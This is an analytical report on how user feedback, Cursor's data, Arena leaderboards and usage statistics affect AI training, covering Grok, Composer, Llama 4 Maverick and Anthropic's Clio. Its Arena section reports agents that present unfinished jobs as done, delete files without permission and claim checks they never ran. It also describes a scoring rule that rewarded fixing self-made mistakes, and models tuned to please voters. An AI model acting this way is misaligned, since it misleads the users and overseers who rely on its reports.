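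Composer's results are more ambiguous. Programmers tend to keep code that works, so a rise in lasting edits probably reflects some improvement in the code. But the figure could also rise if Composer made smaller, safer edits, and Jackson and colleagues do not report whether the user-trained version solved more difficult problems. Other kinds of training produced a much larger change soon afterwards. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5. Composer 2's base model, Kimi K2.5, scored 36.0, and Cursor attributes the gain over it to further training on code and reinforcement learning in simulated environments. CursorBench scores and product measures are not directly comparable, but there is little doubt that these other kinds of training mattered more for difficult programming.

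For its next model, Composer 2.5, Cursor again relied on methods that don't need user reactions. For instance, if the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the training system inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and taught the model to act as it would have with the reminder. The company also used synthetic data, because Composer was beginning to get most of its training problems right.

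User reactions could become more useful as agents take on longer tasks. Most of Composer's users now respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that people will increasingly leave an agent to work alone for hours and then judge the finished result. Cursor would then get fewer reactions, but each would be better evidence of whether the model had done the job.

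## Did Cursor's developer data bring Grok to the frontier?

In 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion, partly to get data about how programmers work with AI. SpaceX had absorbed xAI, the developer of Grok, in February. SpaceX had enormous computing power, but Grok lagged behind its rivals. Grok improved a great deal once Cursor became involved. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on deployment feedback, but it doesn't isolate the effect of Cursor's data, because Grok also got a larger base model, new staff and new training methods at about the same time.

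### What SpaceX paid for

SpaceX and Cursor announced their agreement in April. SpaceX could buy Cursor by the end of the year for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the collaboration, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). Cursor would get access to SpaceX's chips, and the companies would work together on Grok and other models.

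SpaceX gave its reasons in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It wanted access to Cursor's records of prompts, repeated attempts and software design decisions, and wrote, "We expect that access to this data will enhance our model training". It also wanted to offer Grok to more programmers.

The price is poor evidence of what the data was worth. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, judged that SpaceX was paying for Cursor's model and distribution as well as its data. Cursor was reportedly already raising money at a $50 billion valuation, so most of the price reflected what investors thought the business was worth.

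SpaceX already had a lot of user data, since Grok had access to about 350 million posts a day on X. It also had enough computing power to rent about 325,000 chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. But it lacked either data about skilled work or people who knew how to use such data to improve a model, and Cursor had both.

### Grok before and after Cursor

Grok 4.3 was well behind Anthropic's Opus 4.8. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes results from an internal test of the work its engineers do to develop models, such as debugging training systems. Grok 4.3 scored 40.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 55.8%. On AA GDPVal, which rates documents and analyses from many occupations, Grok 4.3 scored 1085 and Opus 4.8 scored 1588.

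SpaceXAI and Cursor released Grok 4.5 in July. Its training included "trillions of tokens" of Cursor data, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. The data covered existing software, how developers work, and what happens when AI agents use tools. SpaceX did not complete its purchase of Cursor until 14 August, so it first got this data through a partnership. A lab without public users could try to make a similar agreement, but another company would still have to serve the developers.

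Grok 4.6 followed in August. According to a footnote in its model card, the model had supplemental training on anonymized Cursor workflow data to improve coding and agentic performance. Supplemental training comes between pretraining and post-training, so the Cursor data added to what the model had already learned from public text and other sources.

The model card gives these scores for Grok and Opus 5, Anthropic's strongest competitor on most of the tests:

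| Test | Kind of work | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | Tasks like those in Cursor | 66.7% | 70.8% | Below 70.8% |
| FrontierCode | Changes that a project's maintainers would accept | 56.6% | 61.3% | 63.6% |
| DeepSWE | Long programming tasks | 54.0% | 67.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-Marathon | Software projects that can take hours | 29.4% | 31.9% | 50.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Difficult command-line tasks | 15.7% | 26.0% | 43.5% |
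| AA GDPVal | Office work | 1526 | 1753 | 1849 |

Grok 4.6 beat every other model tested on CursorBench but trailed Opus 5 on the other coding tests, especially the longest tasks. Training on Cursor sessions may have taught it skills that matter most in Cursor. But Cursor ran CursorBench with its own agent software, so Grok may have benefited from prior exposure to that software.

Another problem with CursorBench is that Cursor accidentally included an old copy of its own code in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on the test. The company could not tell how large the advantage was, and said it had removed the code from the data for future models.

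Grok's weaker results elsewhere make it hard to argue that Cursor's data alone could bring a model to the frontier of programming. But Grok might have done even worse without the data, so these results do not prove that it was useless.

The office-work ratings rose much more. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a lead of d points has an expected win share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Grok 4.5 led Grok 4.3 by 441 points, so evaluators should prefer Grok 4.5's work about 93% of the time. Grok 4.6 should beat Grok 4.5 about 79% of the time, and Opus 5 should beat Grok 4.6 about 63% of the time.

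Since Cursor's users mostly write software, such a large gain in office work suggests that something besides their data improved Grok. Cursor says it used a broader mix of data than for its earlier coding model, including research papers and other knowledge work. But SpaceXAI argues that office work depends on coding ability, because an agent that can write and run code can use almost any digital tool. If so, some of what Grok learned from programmers could carry over to spreadsheets and legal files.

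### What else changed

The table shows how many possible causes changed with each release.

| Step | Cursor data | Other changes | Office-work rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 to 4.5 | Added | Larger base model; Cursor's staff and methods | 1085 → 1526 |
| Grok 4.5 to 4.6 | Still used | Longer supplemental training; model-generated data; better optimizer | 1526 → 1753 |
| Grok 4.6 to 4.7 | Not described | Another larger base model; longer RL on harder tasks | 1605 → 1695, on a different scale |

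The larger base model could also explain the first jump. The model behind Grok in May had 0.5 trillion parameters, and its replacement had 1.5 trillion, according to Aixploria's *Grok V9-Medium*. Larger models usually learn more from the same data, so Grok would probably have improved even without Cursor. Compute increased too. INDmoney, an investment platform, reports that when Cursor described its joint project with SpaceXAI in May, it credited ten times more total compute along with the two companies' combined data and training techniques.

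Cursor's staff may have mattered as much as its logs. For Grok 4.5, Cursor's engineers specified problems and ways to check the solutions, and large groups of AI agents built and tested the RL environments. Some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. A lab could use this method without any users, although knowledge of real programming work presumably helped Cursor choose useful problems.

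SpaceXAI badly needed experienced people. xAI's pretraining team had shrunk to fewer than five people, and four leaders of its coding work had left within months, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*. The essay *Cursor and SpaceX* says a small team had handled coding before Musk made it the whole lab's priority. A company that concentrates on a weakness and brings in a capable team should improve even without new data.

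Cursor's earlier model, Composer 2.5, rivalled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at coding before Grok 4.5 came out, according to The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. So Cursor could already train a strong coding model without Grok's new base. But Composer also drew on Cursor's knowledge of its users, including through the real-time RL described above, so we can't tell how much of its performance came from Cursor's team and how much from the data.

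The step from Grok 4.5 to 4.6 is more informative because both models had Cursor data. The office-work rating still rose by 227 points, about half as much as in the first step. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* attributes the stronger foundation to longer supplemental training with model-generated data, high-quality engineering data, and a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters). Grok 4.5 then wrote new examples for supervised fine-tuning, and other models helped filter out bad ones. Some newer Cursor data may have contributed, but neither company credits it with this gain.

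### Did Grok learn from its competitors?

xAI reportedly trained its coding models directly on answers from Anthropic's Claude for months. The Decoder reports that after Anthropic cut off official access in January, xAI's engineers continued through personal accounts and an intermediary. Musk also acknowledged in court that xAI had "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok. It is unclear whether any of this material went into Grok 4.5, but it could explain part of the improvement.

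Developers use Claude and OpenAI's models inside Cursor, so Cursor's records of their sessions can include those models' plans, code and corrections. Cursor does not say which models' sessions it used or whether it removed the models' answers. If it kept them, Grok could have learned from stronger models as well as from people, as the small models in the WildChat experiments did.

OpenAI had similar concerns about how SpaceX would use its models. It said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that Musk's companies had broken its contracts and terms before, and announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI reversed the decision on 2 December under an agreement with stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs.

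### A test that would isolate the data

SpaceXAI could settle much of the question by training several copies of the same base model. Each copy would get the same amount of compute, the same optimizer and the same post-training. Only the supplemental data would differ:

- One copy would train on Cursor sessions.
- Another would train on an equal amount of public code.
- Others would train on the best substitutes the same budget could buy, such as sessions with paid programmers or model-generated work.

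Independent testers would then compare the copies on tasks from outside Cursor. The counterfactual contribution of Cursor's data would be how much the copy with that data outperformed the copy with the best substitute, rather than how much it outperformed the copy with public code.

SpaceXAI could train two more copies of the model to find out why the data helped. It could train one on only the agents' actions and their results, without the developers' messages. If that copy did just as well, people's reactions would not have been necessary for the improvement. It could train the other without the sessions in which competitors' models wrote the answers, to measure how much Grok learned from those models.

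Outsiders cannot reconstruct this comparison from the published figures. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but Maynard notes in a blog post that Grok 4.5's summary gives only broad size ranges and that nobody has audited it. Without a controlled test, the most plausible conclusion is that Cursor's data helped with programming, especially in Cursor, while the larger model and better training explain much of Grok's wider improvement.

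### Where Grok stands now

When SpaceX announced that it had completed the purchase in August, Musk told Cursor's staff that its AI unit had fallen behind competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Grok 4.7, released later in the year, narrowed the gap on some tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives these results:

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | Anthropic's Fable 5.1 |
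|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | 40.4% | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.3% | 37.6% | 57.9% |
| DeepSWE | 65.2% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Electrical engineering | 53.0% | 64.0% | 56.4% |
| Legal work | 15.8% | 19.6% | 6.7% |
| Office work, GDPval | 1605 | 1695 | 1735 |

Grok is now close to the frontier in office work and ahead of Fable 5.1 in some specialised fields, but remains far behind on long command-line tasks. It no longer leads even on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, where Cursor's data should help most. Anthropic now leads there, so owning Cursor's data was not enough to keep Grok ahead. This does not show that users are unnecessary, because Anthropic also has many programmers as customers and can train on some of their sessions.

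Grok 4.7's Terminal-Bench score nearly doubled after SpaceXAI and Cursor used a larger base model and a longer RL run with more problems that take hours. But Cursor's announcement mostly compares Grok with GPT-5.6 Sol. It includes OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra only for office work, where Grok scored higher. So Grok's overall position may be weaker than the table suggests.

### Did developers leave or stop sharing their data?

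Cursor may train on developers' code, prompts and actions in the editor unless they turn on Privacy Mode, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies. SpaceX and Cursor do not appear to have published how many developers turned it on or how many left after the sale.

Developers had some reasons to reconsider. On 29 August, two weeks after the sale closed, Cursor removed two sentences about how it handles code when it indexes a project, as ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026) records. According to one of them, the readable code used for indexing ceases to exist after each request. The removal gave developers less assurance, though it does not prove that Cursor changed its practice. At the end of November, SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build, a name it already used for its own coding agent.

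The threatened loss of OpenAI's models could also have driven users away from Cursor, but OpenAI extended the November deadline and then decided to keep its models there. Cursor says those models accounted for only about 5% of its traffic. Hours after OpenAI's original announcement, Anthropic said it would add compute for Claude in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext.

Even if many developers switched to Privacy Mode, the immediate effect on Grok might be small, because Grok 4.5 had already been trained on Cursor's data before the sale closed. Later models would lose more if the developers who opted out did the hardest work.

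## Do public model comparison sites help labs build better models?

A developer with no users of its own can still learn which answers people prefer, because some websites collect and sell these judgments. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. Visitors use leading models for free, and Arena records their conversations and their votes for the answers they prefer. They cast 50 million votes between May 2025 and January 2026, according to LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*.

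### How votes become a score

On Arena, a visitor types a request, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names.

Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a strength, written π. The chance that model A beats model B is:

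P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Software finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes and converts them to points. The scale is the same as for Grok's office-work ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. If model A leads model B by 100 points, it is 10^(100/400), or about 1.78, times as strong, so it should win 1.78/2.78 of their battles, or 64%. If B leads a third model by 100 points, A should beat that model about 76% of the time, even if no visitor has compared the two. A model with a 10-point lead should win only about 51% of battles, an advantage few users would notice.

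### What labs get and what they pay

Arena ranks only models that the public can use, but it also tests unreleased ones. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena shows an unreleased model to visitors under an anonymous label until it has at least 1,000 votes or the lab withdraws it. Arena then sends the results privately to the lab and removes the model from the site. It also gives the lab conversation data from these tests to help the lab improve its models. Up to four-fifths of all battles can include an unreleased model.

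A lab that runs a model on its own servers sees every request Arena sends to it. Since July 2025, Arena has also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the model names, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Arena releases only some of the conversations.

Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that by June 2026 these sales were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, although customers pay for what they use and have not committed to spending that much again. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a piece of investor research, explains that the bill depends on the number of battles, votes and prompts. Arena's voters are unpaid, whereas labs pay doctors, lawyers and other experts $60–200 an hour to grade answers. In October investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion.

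LMArena's customers include OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to the press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million*. These companies already have huge numbers of users, so they presumably pay for something those users don't provide. One likely example is direct comparison with rival models, since a ChatGPT user rarely shows OpenAI how Gemini would have answered the same question.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

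*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examines how labs were using Arena. The researchers analysed about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome as well as unusual access to data.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4 and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. It found no private tests by academic labs. A developer could publish the score of the variant it released and keep the other scores secret.

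The data was also unevenly distributed. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all battles. The highest share for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

To measure how useful this data was, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of examples, varying the share that came from Arena battles. They then tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, using an AI judge to compare its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

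| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score (academic knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while academic knowledge fell slightly, so the Arena data made the model much better at answering Arena's users but not more knowledgeable. Some of that improvement may have come from imitating the much stronger models whose answers appear in Arena battles, as in the WildChat experiments.

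Recent Arena data can also help a lab prepare for the requests its models will be tested on, because some requests recur. In a sample of about 197,000 requests, a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

### Luck, selection and Arena's reply

Arena disputed several of these findings. It objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so a gain there does not show what would happen with human voters. It also said that open models had received 40.9% of the battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the study. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding models with downloadable weights brings the study's total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

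The argument over private testing was harder to resolve. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent estimates from simulations: a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena's own analysis found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

Submitting many variants and picking the top scorer gives a lab a lasting lead only if the variants really differ. If a lab submits 50 identical models and each score has a typical error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 11 points too high by chance, and new votes will soon remove that advantage. If the variants' true scores instead typically lie 20 points above or below their average, the best of 27 would be about 40 points better than the average variant, and its lead would last because voters prefer it.

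Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model on the real site, and they scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, though chance could explain part of that gap too.

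Arena sees helping labs find the best version of a model as a benefit of its site. A lab choosing among finished candidates can use the site much as OpenAI uses A/B tests on ChatGPT's users. Willison objected that labs will tune their models to the leaderboard if they can submit dozens and publish only the best score, and that Arena had not addressed this incentive.

Arena did change some of its rules:

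- Since June 2025 it has kept a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena officially listed only 47.
- Since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release, as Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records.
- A lab that wants a score published at launch, before the model is available elsewhere, must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

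Arena did not adopt the study's main recommendations, which were to publish every private score and set a fixed limit on the number of variants. Labs can still test as many variants as Arena has room for and withdraw the ones that do badly.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, and it immediately ranked second on Arena. Users were puzzled because it seemed worse than lower-ranked models. Meta had entered a different version in Arena, one "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

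The tuned version wrote long, enthusiastic answers. According to Surge AI, it responded to "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis, but did not give the time. Meta had made a model that voters liked, but this did not give the public a better one. Optimizing for what people liked also led to the sycophantic GPT-4o update that month, though Meta did not need its own chatbot users to make this mistake.

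Arena already had a partial remedy called style control, which it introduced in 2024. It adds the length and formatting of each answer to the Bradley-Terry calculation:

expected lead in a battle = difference in scores + effect of the difference in style

The software estimates the style effect from many battles in which one answer is longer or has more headings, lists or bold text than the other. Suppose A beats B in 60% of battles, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are usually much longer. If the extra length accounts for 50 of those points, A's lead after style control is 20 points, or a win rate of 53%.

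Style control lowered the tuned Maverick from second place to fifth, still far above the released version. The method adjusts only for the features it measures, so a model can still gain from a friendly or confident tone. It can also overcorrect, since some answers are long because they are complete. Arena has since used the same technique for other biases. In May 2026 it began correcting for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in one type of battle.

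### Can casual voters judge difficult work?

Visitors can easily tell which of two birthday poems is funnier, but judging two proofs or two tax plans takes knowledge and time, and unpaid visitors have little reason to spend an hour on it. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one comparison, the winning answer had invented a line of dialogue from *The Wizard of Oz*. If most of these votes were choices between two answers, a coin toss would have agreed with Surge about as often. However, Surge sells the work of expert graders, so it benefits if people distrust casual voters.

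Another limitation is that visitors ask about some subjects more than others. Singh and colleagues cite a set of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. At the time of their study, Arena also limited requests to 12,000 characters, which is too short to include most contracts or software projects.

Arena has tried to get better evidence from the same audience. In November 2025 it started a separate ranking based on the 5.5% of requests that need the most specialised reasoning. In July 2026 it added another based on both votes and factual accuracy. These changes help with the choice of questions and with factual errors, but people who ask expert questions can't necessarily judge the answers.

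Votes are more informative when the developer wants to satisfy people's taste. In October 2026 Arena described training image models on 5 million of its votes, combined with scores for meeting written criteria. One of these models, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on Arena's ranking of image generators. The same kind of voter supplied the training data and judged the result, so the ranking partly measures how well the model learned Arena voters' taste. Even so, the developer of an image model could get this improvement without any users of its own.

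Arena also found that language models acting as judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people chose those answers. A lab that replaced human raters with its own model would reinforce the model's existing habits, and Arena's votes are a fairly cheap way to check for this.

### From single answers to whole jobs

Arena now also collects evidence from longer tasks. In Code Arena, models build websites and, since July 2026, full applications with databases and other parts that users don't see. People can click through the result, which is easier to judge than a page of code, but they may miss security flaws.

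Agent Arena, which launched in June 2026, rates models on agent tasks without using votes between pairs. A user gives an agent a job, and the agent can search the web, run commands and write files. According to its account of the method, Arena assigns a model to each session at random and compares how the sessions turn out. For example, if users confirm success on 70% of tasks with one model and on 62% with the average model, Arena credits the first model with eight percentage points. Random assignment prevents a model from looking bad merely because programmers choose it for the hardest jobs.

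The current index combines four measures, according to Arena:

- how often users confirm that a task is done
- whether they praise or complain about the work
- how well the model responds to corrections
- how often it causes errors when it runs commands

The first three are the kinds of explicit and implicit feedback that Cursor gets from its own customers. The last comes from the computer, so a lab could measure it without users.

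Such measures can reward the wrong behavior. Arena originally scored a model's response to corrections only when a user had corrected it, so a model had more chances to earn credit if it made more mistakes, and none if it got everything right. Arena fixed this in September 2026 by scoring every turn it could judge. A lab that had used the old score as a reward could have taught its model to make easy mistakes and repair them.

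Records of whole sessions reveal problems that votes miss. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone but present the whole job as finished, which it calls bluffing. A user who doesn't notice may approve the work, but the session record can show what the agent skipped. In October 2026 Arena used 90,000 sessions to compare 27 models on such failures. Even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

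### Could a lab rely on Arena instead of its own users?

Frontier labs could afford to buy from these sites. Arena's annual sales, at the June 2026 rate, equal about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter. A lab could also buy from Arena's competitors, such as Design Arena, whose sales Sacra estimates at $60 million a year. But the supply is not entirely dependable. A third site, Yupp, closed in March 2026 despite attracting more than 1.3 million users and some paying labs, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026), a Chinese news report.

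Arena is a good substitute for a public product when a lab wants to learn which short answers people prefer. A few thousand votes are enough to choose between two versions of a model, and more votes add little. This considerably weakens the argument that a lab must serve the public to find out what people like.

Arena is less adequate as a source of training data on long tasks. Its users gave agents 160,480 tasks in one week of 2026, about 28,000 of which involved writing code. If the 160,480 tasks were divided equally among 27 models, each would get about 6,000, or 850 a day. A lab could learn a great deal from reading 850 real tasks a day, but it would have trouble copying Cursor's real-time RL, which needs far larger batches of fresh user reactions. The lab could pay for a larger share of the traffic, though its competitors would want the same users.

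In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposes that Arena release all of its data, arguing that this would make the leaderboard fairer. Releasing the data would also give a lab without users much of what Google and OpenAI now receive. But users might then be less willing to bring real work to the site, especially because Arena has let them connect their email and documents to its agents since October 2026.

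A lab that wanted to keep its model secret would risk exposing it on Arena, because strangers would be using it, even if they didn't know its name. They could notice an unusual ability or use the model to cause harm. The lab would also depend on other companies to keep releasing their models, because every Arena battle must include a public model and free access to strong models is a large part of why people visit.

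## Do usage statistics and customer demand change what labs research?

A developer with its own product can see what people want a model for and which answers they like. This could steer research. If millions of people start asking about tax returns, for example, the lab can write tests and training tasks about tax. But the published cases in which usage statistics changed something mostly concern safeguards. Customer spending has had a more visible effect. In 2026 it pushed OpenAI towards coding, a skill that also helps labs with their own research.

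### How Anthropic studies chats without reading them

No team could read millions of chats a day, and many of them are private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic has its model Claude read them instead and shows analysts only the patterns. Suppose a woman asks Claude to fix a formula in the accounts of her cousin's bakery in Graz. Clio processes her chat in six steps:

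1. It extracts attributes of the chat, called facets. Software counts the turns, and a model notes the topic, with an instruction to leave out anything private. The bakery chat might become "fix a spreadsheet formula for a small business".
2. It converts each topic into a list of numbers, so that similar topics get similar numbers, and groups them with a standard method called k-means. This method starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each chat to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats the process until the groups settle.
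3. It drops groups with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum.
4. A model reads a sample of chats from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries, and Clio removes any group whose summary could identify a person or a small organisation.
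6. It arranges thousands of groups under a few dozen headings. An analyst can start at "analyse business data" and work down to spreadsheet formulas, or colour the map by how often Claude refused to help.

To measure accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real chats change subject more often than artificial ones, so 94% is probably close to a best case. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. The method has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, though, because Clio's output is free text.

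Clio is cheap. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so almost any developer with users could afford something similar.

The minimum group size protects people's privacy but hides rare problems. If the minimum is 50, a pattern in a sample of a million conversations must occur at least once in every 20,000 to appear in the results. In a sample of 5,000, it would have to occur in 1% of conversations. A large audience therefore helps a lab notice unusual uses, though a small one is enough to find common ones. Clio also analyzes only what happens in the chat, so Anthropic wouldn't learn whether the bakery's accounts balanced.

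### OpenAI's fixed categories

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI researchers with the economist David Deming and others, used GPT-5 to label messages from about a million conversations. GPT-5 assigned each message one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. It also labelled whether the message was about work, and whether the user was asking for information, wanted a task done, or was just expressing a feeling.

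The HBS AI Institute notes that the researchers never saw the messages. They compared use across occupations in a secure system that released results only for groups of 100 or more users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

Fixed categories make it easy to compare usage from month to month, but they can't reveal a use that nobody put on the list. Anthropic designed Clio to find such uses.

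The labels for quality are a more serious weakness. OpenAI validated its classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations that people had also labelled. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the method by Thoughtful Technologist, points out how little those people agreed with each other. They scored 0.46 on the topic and only 0.13 on how well the interaction had gone, where 1 would be perfect agreement. OpenAI's study is therefore a fair guide to what people use ChatGPT for but a very poor guide to where it fails them, which is what researchers looking for something to fix need to know more.

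### What the numbers could tell a researcher

Practical guidance, writing and searches for information made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use in the 2025 study, while programming accounted for 4.2% of messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that multimedia was the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages. That growth followed the release of a new image model in April 2026. The growth shows that a finished project was popular, which might justify a successor, but it could not have prompted OpenAI to start the project.

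Early in the year, OpenAI (2026) found that content creation, health-related documentation and information retrieval were the fastest-growing work tasks. Health documentation is specific enough that a lab could hire doctors to write tests for it. But these figures cover only accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical use, because they leave out Codex and enterprise customers.

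Anthropic publishes a similar series called the Economic Index. In its June 2026 report, explanations were the most common output of ordinary Claude conversations, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%. Code and technical work made up about a sixth. Producing a blog post or article took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat, compared with a median of one human prompt in Claude Code.

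A researcher could reasonably take that as a reason to train models to do long tasks without supervision. It also gives developers fewer corrections and complaints per task to learn from.

Failures are harder to count. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Economic primitives* introduced a measure of success based on Claude's answers to questions about anonymised transcripts. According to *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), an unofficial summary, Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks that required a college education. If so, it failed at about a third of them, which would be a large target for research. But researchers can't tell from the percentage what to fix, and transcripts don't show whether a report held up when the user's manager read it.

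Common uses can mislead labs about what to research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. People analysed data in 33.7% of ordinary sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, but Anthropic estimates that researchers spend only 27.6% of their time on data analysis. Surveyed scientists considered finding ideas and gathering data more important to their results.

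People tend to use a model for work it already does well, so a lab that set its research priorities by session counts would keep improving data analysis. The survey is a better guide to what the model lacks, and a lab can survey scientists without offering a model to the public.

### Which findings led to a change?

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Anthropic couldn't predict every way this ability might go wrong, so it ran Clio on a large sample of the sessions. Its safety team used the results to refine its safeguards and to act against accounts that broke the rules. For this kind of work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group size and the privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace a pattern back to the accounts involved.

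Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to produce keywords for search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across accounts did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. A lab probably couldn't have found this abuse without outside users, but outside users were also the source of it.

Clio's findings about Anthropic's safety filters are a borderline case. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning the conversations in each group were, then compared these ratings with how often the filters flagged the conversations. The ratings and flagging rates mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the filters wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive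 themes. Tamkin and colleagues say such findings can be used to improve the filters, but give no before-and-after results.

OpenAI's decision to pay more attention to personal advice, described earlier, is another documented change, and it too concerned safety.

Companies have mostly asserted, without showing evidence, that usage and customer demand shape their research on making models more capable. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, says that pairing research with real-world use speeds up feedback and learning, but his statement gives no example. Anthropic's *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition of the Economic Index, describes the series as a way to help researchers and policymakers prepare for AI's economic effects, which is a different purpose from choosing what to train.

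Labs rarely explain why they picked a particular training task, so there may be unpublished cases where usage statistics or customer demand changed what they researched. But message counts can't have been decisive at OpenAI, which made programming a top priority even though it was a small share of what people typed into ChatGPT.

### The "code red"

Before that, OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which outperformed OpenAI's best model on several tests. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red". In a memo, he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that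 he wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks.

The memo also set a target that depended on popularity. Altman wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of "things like LM arena", according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*.

OpenAI's executives presented this as routine. Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described the code red as a way to force the company to focus. Chen said that OpenAI had declared several before, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

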